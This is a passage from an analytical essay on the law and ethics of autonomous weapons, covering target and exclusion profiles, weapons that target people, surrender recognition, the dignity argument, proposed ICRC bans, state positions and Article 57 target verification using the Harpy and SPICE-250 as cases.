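The ICRC proposes to avoid much of this difficulty by restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It generally counts enemy weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships among these. Their contribution to military action changes less from hour to hour, and they are usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the signature of a military submarine, but a weapon designed to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over would probably also strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

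Among the six cases in the table, this restriction would allow weapons against the tank and the radar and rule them out against the lorry, the bridge and the ambulance. An army would lose almost nothing by giving up the bridge, since bridges don't move and a commander can aim at them. It would lose more by giving up the lorry, because supply vehicles are valuable targets and hard to locate, which makes them well suited to a weapon that can search. The restriction would also matter more in some wars than in others, since an army facing tanks could still use these weapons but one facing fighters in pick-up trucks mostly could not.

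The category's boundary is unclear in places. Armies and builders buy lorries from the same factories, and a lorry in permanent army service is arguably military by nature even though it has exactly the same outline as a builder's. The ICRC refers to "typical military vehicles" and does not list lorries, which suggests a narrow reading. The proposal also works only on a narrow reading, because it depends on military objects looking different from civilian ones.

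The restriction also does not settle the second part of the legal test, because a burnt-out tank is still military equipment but destroying it offers no advantage. The ICRC says that even objects of this kind can be classified in advance only "to some extent", which allows for such cases.

A more serious weakness is that the restriction applies to the intended targets, but the weapon can harm anything that matches its profile. A manufacturer could design a weapon for tanks, give it a profile that responds to any hot engine, and truthfully say that it is meant only for objects that are military by nature. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have had the same problem with the word "designed". The restriction is still worth having because it removes the cases in which even a perfect sensor would fail. It isn't enough on its own, and the ICRC combines it with requirements that users understand what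 could trigger a strike and activate these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

### Describing what the weapon must not strike

Designers could also add an exclusion profile, which describes things that should make the weapon hold fire. The instruction then becomes "strike x unless y is near", where x might be a vehicle of a certain shape and heat and y a red cross. The designers also have to encode "near", which could mean on the vehicle itself, so that the emblem helps to identify the target, or within the blast radius, so that the weapon spares both an ambulance and a tank beside it.

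In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), the Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz make the best-developed case for something like this. They propose "minimally-just AI", software that recognises only a short list of things that are impermissible to attack and can do nothing except stop a strike. They contrast it with more ambitious schemes such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that assesses each proposed lethal action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and so has to reason about everything that is permissible, including proportionality.

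In Galliott and Scholz's design, people choose the target through the normal military process and order the strike. On the way, software in the weapon checks the target area for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, the weapon aborts. Galliott and Scholz cite a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing and a missile that hit a Red Cross facility, and argue that a weapon with an advanced seeker could have aborted such strikes. The software can only stop an attack, so even if it fails to recognise a red cross, the people in the target area are no worse off than they would be without it.

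They also answer the objection that enemy troops would paint red crosses on their tanks. Doing so is perfidy, which is a war crime in some circumstances, and a new red cross would be easy to check with the Red Cross. Planners who knew that a marking was false could have the weapon ignore it. The weapon would log its actions so that people could review the decision later.

The recognition software might be easier to fool than the planners. Galliott and Scholz discuss experiments in which researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on a stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. Someone might use the same trick to hide a red cross from a weapon, or to paint one that only a weapon could detect. Another team tested a system that first located the sign in the scene and then classified it, and found that it was right every time. Galliott and Scholz find this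 reassuring but call for more research, and they suggest sharing code and pictures of emblems openly so that anyone can test them. *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the argument, describes the detection tasks as ranging from easy to more difficult. A red cross on a white roof is presumably easier to detect than a wounded soldier.

This case is strong for weapons that people aim, but much of its strength depends on a person having already chosen the target, and nobody does that for each strike by an autonomous weapon. The answer to false emblems is weakened most. Planners can program a bomb with the markings expected at one known building, but they can't do that for a weapon whose targets nobody has identified yet, so every red cross it detects is unexpected. The enemy could then protect a whole tank regiment by painting red crosses on its tanks, unless the commander switched off the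 exclusion profile and left real ambulances exposed.

### Moyes's objections

In his 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes discusses a version of the idea that people often raise at the CCW, in which an autonomous weapon deactivates itself when it detects an ambulance. He expects this to do more harm than good in most cases.

Moyes's main objection concerns the presumption of civilian status. Under Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A similar rule covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Moyes extends the presumption to things in general, which for objects goes slightly beyond its wording but fits the definition of a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. An attacker needs a positive reason to treat a lorry as a target.

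An exclusion profile can make people's safety depend on displaying a sign, as when a weapon strikes lorries unless they carry a red cross. The law provides emblems for medical services, cultural property and civil defence, but most civilian things, such as a farmer's lorry, have none. This objection applies fully if the commander treats the absence of a red cross as one of the grounds for thinking that a lorry is military, but not if the commander already has good grounds for thinking that everything matching the target profile is military and adds the exclusion profile only as an extra precaution.

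Moyes also worries that if people learn that a red cross stops certain weapons, more of them will misuse it. Soldiers who keep finding false red crosses may stop respecting genuine ones, which would endanger even patients who were never at risk from autonomous weapons.

Exclusion profiles can also produce false matches and miss real ones. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and mud, darkness or the viewing angle can hide their markings. Something harmless may also look like a protected object and stop a lawful strike. Suppose that each object near a tank has a 1% chance of wrongly matching the exclusion profile, independently of the others. With two objects nearby, the weapon needlessly holds fire about 2% of the time. With 50, as in a town, it does so about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To predict what the weapon will do, a commander would need to know what matches each profile and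 which objects tend to be near each other. Moyes thinks that anything beyond the most basic exclusion profile would soon resemble a target profile that changes during use.

His last objection is that exclusion profiles may lead to more use of force. A commander who would never activate a weapon over a poorly known area might do so if the weapon seemed able to avoid civilians. The machine would then take over the human duty to assess and minimise incidental harm in the areas the commander knew least about.

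An exclusion profile could increase the number of wrong strikes if commanders respond to it by using the weapon more. If they used the weapon exactly as before, the profile could only remove things from the set that the weapon strikes, except that a weapon that holds fire near an ambulance keeps its warhead and may go on to hit a farmer's lorry that it would otherwise never have reached. Suppose that the profile prevents a share c of false matches, and that commanders respond by letting the weapon examine k times as many objects. For a weapon that can strike repeatedly, the expected number of wrong strikes is multiplied by k × (1 − c). If the profile prevents 80% of false matches, wrong strikes fall as long as the weapon examines fewer than five times as many objects, and double if it examines ten times as many.

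Nobody has published evidence of how commanders would respond, so Moyes's prediction is plausible but unproven. To address the risk, he suggests a rule that commanders should not assume the weapon will recognise and avoid civilians when they estimate the civilian harm an attack may cause. They could still fit the weapon with the exclusion profile, but this would not make an otherwise impermissible attack permissible.

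A drawback of the rule is that commanders must ignore a safeguard even after good tests have shown that it works. The ICRC's position on technical safeguards suggests a way to limit this drawback. The ICRC holds that features such as self-deactivation do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, but are relevant to the choice between weapons. A commander could therefore judge whether an attack would be lawful without the exclusion profile, and then, if two weapons both pass, be required to choose the one that has it.

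Lists of protected places avoid some of these problems. Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites into weapons. The weapon then only has to determine its own location, because people have already judged the status of each building. Such a list goes out of date when a field hospital moves, and leaving a house off the list does not make it a lawful target.

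Moyes describes an exclusion that he finds less troubling. A ship's missile defence system could stop firing automatically when its radar shows that an aircraft is about to cross the line of fire. The software would need to know only the aircraft's position and course, not whether it was civilian. Few kinds of protected object are likely to enter the line of fire, and designers can anticipate how they will appear on radar. The ship may have to let a missile come closer while the aircraft passes, which endangers the crew, but they can understand this risk beforehand. Moyes's condition is that the crew must not treat the feature as a reason to leave the system running continuously or to watch it less closely.

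## Profiles that describe people

A tank is military by nature, whereas an enemy soldier is a lawful target because of their role in an armed force, and only until they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A designer who wants a weapon to find people must choose proxies for that role. The profile could describe any human body, someone who looks like a fighter, or a member of some group.

### Bodies, fighters and groups

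A profile meant to match any person might use body heat, an upright outline or, as in an anti-personnel mine, weight on a plate. Sensors can detect these fairly well, but the profile matches medics, prisoners and children as readily as soldiers. Whoever chose where to use the weapon therefore has to make sure that only lawful targets are there.

A profile of a supposed combatant adds a uniform, a weapon or a kind of behaviour. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow describes a weapon that would treat every body-sized heat source as an enemy soldier if it was within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This profile would also match police officers, hunters and farmers guarding their animals. Enemy medics may wear their army's uniform and carry a light weapon without losing their protection from attack. Maya Brehm argues in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note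 for Article 36, that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a valid target, even when combined with their clothing, gestures, height and location. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (Automated Decision Research, 2023) cites a UN expert's concern that a weapon could not judge whether a disabled person's assistive device made them a threat.

Behaviour is no easier to encode, because a camera can record the same scene whether or not the law allows an attack. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them is still protected from attack. If the civilian is stealing them for the enemy, the theft counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the civilian for as long as it lasts.

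A profile of a group would use signs of age, sex or ethnicity, such as build, face, skin colour or dress. Even perfect recognition of these traits would not separate lawful targets from civilians, because the law does not make anyone a target for being a man of 25. Suppose a district has 10,000 men of fighting age, of whom 200 are fighters. A profile that recognised men of fighting age perfectly would match 49 civilians for every fighter. Suppose the profile also requires a rifle, which 80% of the fighters and 5% of the other men carry. It would then match 160 fighters and 490 civilians, so about three in four matches would still be wrong.

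### Military-age men and biased labels

People have also made this mistake without machines. In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved their innocence after their deaths. The reported practice was a way of counting the dead, not a rule for choosing targets. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence denied that the government treated all such men near a target as combatants. The Pentagon revised its law of war manual in 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

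In "signature strikes", United States drone crews attacked groups of men whose identities they did not know but who showed characteristics that analysts associated with terrorism. People took part in every strike, so the drones were not autonomous weapons. Brehm treats the strikes as a warning because the categories for selecting targets did not fit the legal definitions of a lawful target and weakened the protection of civilian men of military age in particular. The law of war forbids adverse distinctions between protected people on grounds such as sex or race. It is especially hard to justify attacking people for a characteristic they cannot easily change.

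A learned profile could contain such a presumption without anyone having written it down. If developers trained a model on past strike footage in which analysts had labelled nearly every dead man a combatant, the model would learn to classify men as combatants. Tests that used the same labels would show high accuracy because the labels would contain the same error. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) warns of attacks based on biased datasets. The warning concerns software that recommends targets to people, but an autonomous weapon trained on the same data would have the same fault and no analyst to notice it.

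The best-known measurements of biased classification come from civilian face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces by sex. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A weapon that used the program with the 34.7% error rate to look for men would misidentify about a third of darker-skinned women as men. These results are old and come from clear photographs of faces, and newer models are much better at such tasks. Better recognition would reduce these errors but would not fix problems with the labels themselves.

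### Surrender, wounds and civilian life

The practical objection to profiles of people is that they will lead to the killing of people whom the law protects. The ICRC's version runs roughly as follows:

1. The law forbids attacks on civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities, and on anyone who is surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless.
2. Whether a person belongs to one of these groups depends on conduct, intentions and context, and can change within seconds.
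3. Sensor readings matched against a general description cannot reliably reveal this.
4. The user has to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before activation, without knowing who will trigger it or when.
5. Using such a weapon in realistic combat therefore carries a significant risk of unlawful killing.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising their hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

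Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, explains that surrender is harder for a weapon to recognise than a tank because the weapon has to identify what people are doing, as well as what they are, and then work out what they mean by it. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting, to have the enemy realise this, and to make it unreasonable for the enemy to miss it. Some soldiers only pretend to surrender, and if a weapon spared everyone with raised hands, they could raise theirs until it flew away and then go back to fighting. To ignore raised hands in such cases, the weapon would have to tell a false surrender from a real one.

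In 2015 Sparrow wrote that reliable real-time object recognition in natural conditions was beyond the best computer vision, and expected recognising surrender to stay difficult for perhaps decades. This is now partly dated, because current models can describe raised hands and a dropped rifle in clear video without special training. Smoke, darkness and brief views from above remain problems, and so does working out intentions. A drone also cannot take anyone prisoner. Under the instructions for surrendering to a drone that Ukraine's armed forces published in December 2022, a human pilot watches the soldier and leads them to troops who can take them into custody.

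Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. A person could approve each attack, but then the weapon would no longer be autonomous and would be useless where the enemy jams its radio link. The weapon could attack only troops who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered, but troops would soon learn to stop firing when it was near. Soldiers could carry beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. That might work for ships and aircraft, but it is hard to imagine every infantry soldier carrying a beacon, let alone every member of a militia, and anyone who had lost theirs would be unable to surrender. Moyes found the same problem with exclusion profiles, which would also make people's safety depend on displaying a sign.

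### Could machines do better than soldiers?

The most important reply to the practical objection is that human soldiers also kill people who are surrendering. Soldiers are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful, and they may shoot first because waiting could get them killed. Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, argues that a machine can wait because it does not need to protect itself. If machines recognised surrender better than soldiers do, replacing soldiers with them would save lives. In a 2023 article, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately and reasons calmly. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, therefore compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers.

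Such weapons could also protect the soldiers of the army that uses them, because it would not have to send people to clear a trench. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) note that the law of war has never been meant to ensure a fair fight, and that states have a legitimate interest in reducing the risk to their own forces. An army that gives up an effective weapon may be accepting more deaths among its own conscripts, which is a serious moral drawback.

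How good a machine would have to be depends on the standard. Sparrow describes three:

- The machine recognises surrender as often as soldiers actually do in war.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort.
- It is almost never wrong.

Arkin favours the standard of actual soldiers. Sparrow thinks this suits someone who cares only about reducing the total harm, but that anyone who believes surrendering soldiers have a right to protection should ask for at least reasonable effort. Sparrow does not choose between the two standards. An army should not owe a surrendering soldier less because it has sent a machine, and the law gives some support to reasonable effort, since Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight.

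No public evidence shows that any weapon meets even the lowest standard in combat. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. Guyot and Moyes likewise see a pattern of more attacks with very little human evaluation. These observations mostly concern wars in which people approved the targets, so they don't establish how an autonomous weapon used against soldiers would perform. But they make it doubtful that armies would use better recognition to kill fewer people rather than to attack more often.

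Accuracy would not fully answer the fourth premise either, because the user still has to judge every strike in advance. Sparrow contrasts this with firing a torpedo that may run for up to forty minutes. If the ship surrenders during that time, sinking it is a tragedy but not a crime, because someone checked the ship before firing. When a weapon searches for hours, nobody has checked any of the people it finds. The ICRC adds that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds, particularly in swarms, may amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that nobody survives. Sparrow thinks this depends on whether the rule requires an army to safeguard the enemy's chance to surrender, or only forbids deliberately taking that chance away. He ends his article undecided about such weapons.

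### The dignity argument

The moral objection would remain even if the machine made no mistakes. Brehm distinguishes targeting the wrong people from "targeting people wrongly", and her argument about the latter can be set out like this:

1. Deliberately killing a person is acceptable only if a human being decides to do it for a reason that applies to that person, and is free to decide otherwise.
2. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon approves a description and never considers the individual who later fits it.
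3. Nobody therefore makes the required decision about that individual, who dies because some sensor readings matched.
4. Killing a person this way treats them as an object and denies their dignity, even if they were a lawful target.

In support of the first premise, Brehm points out that the law allows a commander to spare someone who fits the description of a lawful target, and argues that the commander must keep exercising this discretion. Writing the decision into software beforehand gives up that discretion. She also thinks that somebody should be able to explain briefly why a particular person died. In an earlier study for the Geneva Academy, *Defending the Boundary* (2017), she wrote that force is arguably illegal if nobody could ever establish afterwards whether it was justified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones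 in the digital scopes of weapons".

Critics reply that people in war have never received this kind of attention. A gun crew shelling a wood does not consider the soldiers there individually, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons pose no special threat to human dignity, because it makes little difference to the victims whether a person or a machine directed the weapon. And if an accurate machine would kill fewer civilians, it seems strange to reject it to protect the dignity of the people who would die without it.

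Defenders of the argument can easily answer the example of anti-personnel mines, since most states have banned them, although mainly because of the harm they do to civilians. Artillery is harder to answer. Defenders can say that the battery commander has at least considered that wood at that hour, and could hold fire on learning that the soldiers there were trying to surrender. This is a real difference, but defenders who rely on it concede that nobody has to consider each individual. The first premise as stated would condemn most artillery fire, which few defenders want.

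A weaker premise would require only that someone consider the particular situation in which people will die. It would allow the shelling and rule out a drone that searches for people for six hours over ground nobody is watching. But it might also allow a commander to activate a weapon for two minutes over a trench full of enemy soldiers while scouts watch the trench. With this premise, the dignity argument supports strict limits on time and place better than it supports a complete ban.

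In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow bases the argument instead on the idea that fighters owe their enemies some respect as human beings, even in war. The strongest form of his argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a soldier's means of killing, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, on what people take such a killing to express. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a prohibition. Conventions of respect do matter in war. For example, armies are expected to treat the enemy's dead decently even though the dead cannot suffer. But conventions vary and change, and someone who does not already find these weapons degrading has little reason to be persuaded.

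The practical objection is therefore the better basis for a ban on targeting people. It relies on rules that states already accept, and evidence could in principle disprove it.

### A tank, a motorcycle and a sentry gun

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used so that they are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and on any whose target profile otherwise represents a person. Most of the quoted phrase comes from the definition of an anti-personnel mine, but the words "or used" make the ban wider than that definition, so a manufacturer could not rely only on what it designed the weapon to do.

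A crewed tank would remain a permissible target under the ban. The weapon responds to the tank's engine and outline, and would respond in the same way if the tank were driving itself. The dignity argument does not easily explain why this should be allowed, since the crew are also killed without anyone having considered them. Brehm accepts that many of her objections also apply to weapons against objects, but thinks that such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances. The practical objection explains the difference more easily, because a tank remains military equipment from one hour to the next. Sparrow also notes that crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and getting out. A machine could plausibly learn to recognise that, but it would also have to hold fire, which the wording of the ban does not require.

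A rifleman on a motorcycle is harder to classify, because a manufacturer could say that its weapon targets motorcycles. One useful test is whether any of the readings that produce a match come from a human body. If the profile requires the rider's outline or body heat, it represents a person and the ban applies. If it requires only the engine and wheels, the ban arguably doesn't apply, though almost every strike on a moving motorcycle will hit someone riding it. The ICRC's separate restriction to objects that are military by nature would close this gap, since motorcycles are mostly civilian. Both rules are therefore needed. By the same test, the ban covers a weapon said to target only rifles if it finds them by looking for the people carrying them.

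The sentry gun in a closed zone is the hardest case for supporters of the ban. An army could fence a strip of border, put up warning signs, remove everyone who lives there, and set a gun to fire at anything human. If the fence keeps civilians out, the gun won't hit any. Brehm objects to such zones because anyone found inside may have to prove that they are not a target, which reverses the presumption of civilian status. A shepherd who climbs through a broken fence is still a civilian. A zone without civilians can also contain people who are surrendering. North Korean soldiers, for example, have defected on foot across the heavily guarded demilitarised zone.

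The proposed ban would prohibit this gun "in all circumstances", even if the fence were perfect and nobody ever tried to surrender. But the army could keep the gun if a guard looked at the camera picture and decided whether to fire. A cable can connect the guard to a fixed gun, so jamming is not much of a problem. The army would lose little under the ban, and the guard can recognise a shepherd or a defector.

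A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would disadvantage an army more at a moving front. Armies already use remotely piloted drones to hunt individual soldiers in Ukraine, and an army whose radio links keep failing has an obvious reason to automate its drones. The ICRC argues that a ban would be most effective before anti-personnel autonomous weapons appear. Its 2026 working paper adds two risks that do not depend on how well the weapons perform in battle. Police could adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals could acquire them. These risks favour a complete ban over a rule that permits only very accurate weapons, because a criminal would ignore the rule's conditions.

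### Which governments want a ban

Many more states support a treaty on autonomous weapons than clearly support a ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, but criticises states for not addressing anti-personnel weapons in the draft text. Austria and Palestine both formally proposed a ban on systems that target people in 2023, according to Automated Decision Research. Early in 2026, some participants in the Geneva talks asked for an explicit prohibition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The ICRC found no such prohibition in the draft that the chair of the talks circulated that July, and said that this significantly undermined the text.

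Germany's position shows that support for a ban can be narrower than it sounds. In October 2019 the German army's development office published a paper that raised particular concerns about weapons intended mainly for use against people. Brehm notes that the paper treated a ban on lethal anti-personnel systems as sufficient, but added several further conditions to its definition of those systems and excluded weapons with more than one purpose. Such a ban might not cover a weapon that could attack both vehicles and people.

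The clearest opponents, Russia and the United States, reject binding rules of any kind. They argue that existing law is enough (Al-Monitor, 2026). At the talks in March 2026, the US delegation also rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 failed to start treaty negotiations after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Apart from the ban on anti-personnel mines, no treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons that target people.

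## Verifying a target that is not yet known when the weapon is activated

A commander has reports of enemy rocket launchers somewhere in a valley and sends an autonomous weapon to find them. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are lawful targets. But at activation nobody knows which launcher the weapon will strike, or whether it will strike a launcher. The commander can confirm that rocket launchers in general are military equipment, but this doesn't establish what will match the profile twenty minutes later.

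Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the commander cannot finish verifying the target before launch, because part of the duty to verify concerns an object nobody has found yet. Sari thinks the law lets the weapon carry out that part if it can do so well enough. The ICRC holds that people must make every legal judgement about the attack by the time they activate the weapon.

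### Four elements of verification

Article 57 does not explain how to verify a target. Its drafters left this open on purpose, so that differently organised armies could work out the details. From the wording, the drafting history and military practice, Sari derives four elements:

1. Gather information about the object and its surroundings.
2. Judge how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether the object is a military objective and whether any other rule protects it (legal characterisation).
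4. Confirm that the object the weapon is about to strike is the one that the other steps were about (individuation).

Suppose a surveillance drone films a long vehicle under netting. An analyst checks how old the footage is and whether another source supports it. The commander concludes that the vehicle is a rocket launcher and therefore a military objective. Before the battery fires, an observer confirms that the launcher is still there and that a lorry has not taken its place. Without this check, the battery could destroy a lorry even if the intelligence about the launcher was excellent.

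NATO's procedure for planned strikes spreads verification over several stages. Staff build a folder on each candidate target, test the intelligence behind it, and formally review whether the target is lawful. The review relies on the folder's description of the target and may come weeks before the strike. The unit that carries out the strike must therefore still make a "positive identification", which means being reasonably certain that the thing in front of it is a valid military objective. In Sari's analysis, the duty to verify is complete only then. A target's status can change between the review and the strike. In the British military manual's example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere.

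Attackers must make every feasible effort to verify a target, but a mistake does not by itself breach this duty. The drafters rejected an earlier text requiring attackers to "ensure" that targets were military. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, a target gets the benefit of the doubt under the British manual only if the doubt is substantial, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not.

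Norway's standard is precise enough to apply to the earlier example of one launcher among 1,000 lorries. A weapon with one warhead hit the launcher 57% of the time and a lorry 39% of the time, so if it hit anything, the chance that it hit the launcher was about 59%, which just meets the standard. In an area twice as large, that chance falls to 39% and the same weapon fails.

Sari doubts that any fixed level of certainty is correct. He thinks the level should depend on the military advantage at stake and on how bad a mistake would be. This makes the problem harder for an autonomous weapon, because both depend on which object it finds, and the designers have to set its threshold before anyone knows which object that will be.

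### Why approving a class does not verify a member

Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether a particular object detected by a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that Article 57 concerns the identification of the particular object. An ICRC draft of 1958 already required attackers to make sure that the objectives were military and "duly identified", and the American law of war manual requires them to confirm that the person or object is the intended target.

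Courts have also looked at particular targets. In the Strugar case, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the defence that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the tribunal's appeal judges held that the kind of zone in which an attack took place did not make it lawful, and required an assessment of each incident.

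People had aimed the weapons in these cases, so the judgments are better evidence of what an attacker must verify than of when the attacker must finish verifying it. On timing, Sari relies on the continuing nature of the duty, which requires attackers to keep collecting and evaluating information until the strike. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, even a target's place on an approved list does not discharge the duty. When a commander activates a weapon that will find its own target, there is not yet an object to which the fourth element can apply, so that element remains unresolved until the weapon has selected one.

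A commander can sometimes verify every possible target without knowing which one the weapon will strike. If scouts have examined all six vehicles in a walled depot and found that each is a launcher, the weapon can strike any of them, because the commander has checked each vehicle rather than only approving launchers as a class. The ICRC's approach depends on something like this, since it requires users to judge every possible strike in advance. They can do so for the depot as long as no other vehicle enters, but not for a valley that nobody has surveyed.

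### A "specific military objective"

How the rule against indiscriminate attacks applies depends on the meaning of "specific military objective". If "the enemy's rocket launchers in this valley" counted as one specific objective, a commander could direct an attack at all of them together and make most of the legal assessment before launch. Wood's defence of anti-tank weapons that may also hit construction vehicles depends on this kind of reading.

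There is some support for assessing a group of targets together. Britain, France, Germany, the United States and several other states hold that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts a limited version of this. In its example, a force sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air-defence system. When judging proportionality, the commander may consider what each radar's destruction contributes to the whole attack, because the radars belong to one composite objective. Additional Protocol I forbids bombarding several clearly separate objectives as though they were one in a town or other area where civilians are concentrated. Because the rule covers only such areas, one could argue that commanders have more freedom to group targets in open country.

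By contrast, the ICRC treats each time a weapon selects and strikes a person or object as a separate attack, even though it thinks that all of these attacks begin at activation. It also insists that an "attack as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits. Sari cites the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven, who held that commanders cannot rely only on abstract categories because they must judge an objective in the circumstances ruling at the time. According to Sari, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik observes that on the narrowest reading, where every firing is its own attack, the law would come close to ruling out autonomous weapons altogether. Kwik traces much of the disagreement about these weapons to different ideas of what one attack is.

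The dispute matters less for verification than for proportionality. Even if all the launchers in the valley were one objective, a person or a system would still have to establish that the object in the sensor's view was a launcher and not, for example, a lorry. A broad reading mainly helps the attacker by letting the commander count the advantage of several strikes together when assessing proportionality. It helps least where launchers are scattered and unconnected, because the ICRC would then judge the advantage of each strike separately.

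### The Harpy

Sari uses two cases to show what the users do and what the weapon does. The first is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy flies to an area they have set and circles there, detecting radar emissions. Its software compares each signal with a library of known hostile systems. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

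Before launch, people do the legal characterisation by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. They also compile the library and set how closely a signal must match it. After launch, the weapon collects signals, tests them against the library and singles out one emitter. It therefore performs at least part of the other three elements.

Sari considers the machine's share of verification modest, for two reasons. The signal itself places the object in the category, so matching it directly applies a judgement that people have already made. The weapon also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so it does not have to track one object among many for long. This case is about as favourable as possible, provided that the library is correct and no friendly army or civilian airport uses the same radar as the enemy.

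### A weapon like the SPICE-250

The second case is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli glide bomb that its maker advertises as having automatic target recognition. In standard use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The maker has said that users decide, as a matter of their own policy, whether a bomb may strike something else if it can't find its assigned target. A user could therefore shift target selection between human and machine without changing the bomb's basic design.

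Sari imagines a weapon of this kind that does much more on its own. Its users send it to search an area for two categories of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are. The weapon detects objects with a camera, classifies them using learned features, and ranks them if several qualify. It then selects one, tracks it, and confirms the match before impact. Before launch, people have approved both categories and the profiles, set the required certainty, and decided how the weapon should rank its targets.

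| Element | Harpy | SPICE-250-type weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects emissions | People supply the training examples; the weapon finds objects with its camera |
| Judging reliability | People set the required match; the weapon tests each signal | People set the required certainty; the weapon scores each object on learned features |
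| Legal characterisation | People, before launch, for one category | People, before launch, for each category |
| Confirming the particular object | The weapon, from the signal itself | The weapon, from learned features, while tracking the object until impact |

The two columns differ most in the quality of the evidence. A learned feature is a proxy for being a self-propelled gun, and users may not know which features the model relies on. The second weapon also has to avoid confusing its chosen target with another vehicle between detection and impact. Sari adds that if this weapon could adjust its own target profile or the level of certainty it requires, it would begin to change the legal characterisation that people had approved.

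When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one that can be attacked with the least expected danger to civilians. Suppose the weapon finds two identical guns, one in an empty field and the other beside a farmhouse. If it ranks them by how confident it is in each match, it may well choose the one by the farmhouse. The designers could include the danger to civilians in the ranking, but the weapon would then have to detect the farmhouse and estimate who was inside. Sari points out that people cannot complete this comparison before launch, because they do not yet know which targets the weapon will find.

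No known weapon runs the whole targeting process by itself. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya in 2020 had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that even if the report is accurate, it doesn't establish that the drones did the earlier work of developing targets, checking intelligence and reviewing legality.

### Proportionality before the target is known

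A strike can be unlawful even if the weapon has verified its target correctly. Suppose two rocket launchers of the same model both match the profile and are military objectives, but one is in an olive grove and the other is in the courtyard of a block of flats. Destroying the first might harm no civilians, while destroying the second might kill twenty.

Sari argues that nobody can complete a proportionality assessment without knowing the target's nature, function, location and surroundings. The proportionality rule also applies only to an attack on a military objective, so verification has to come first. If the weapon picks out the target after activation, the proportionality assessment and the choice of weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm also have to come after activation.

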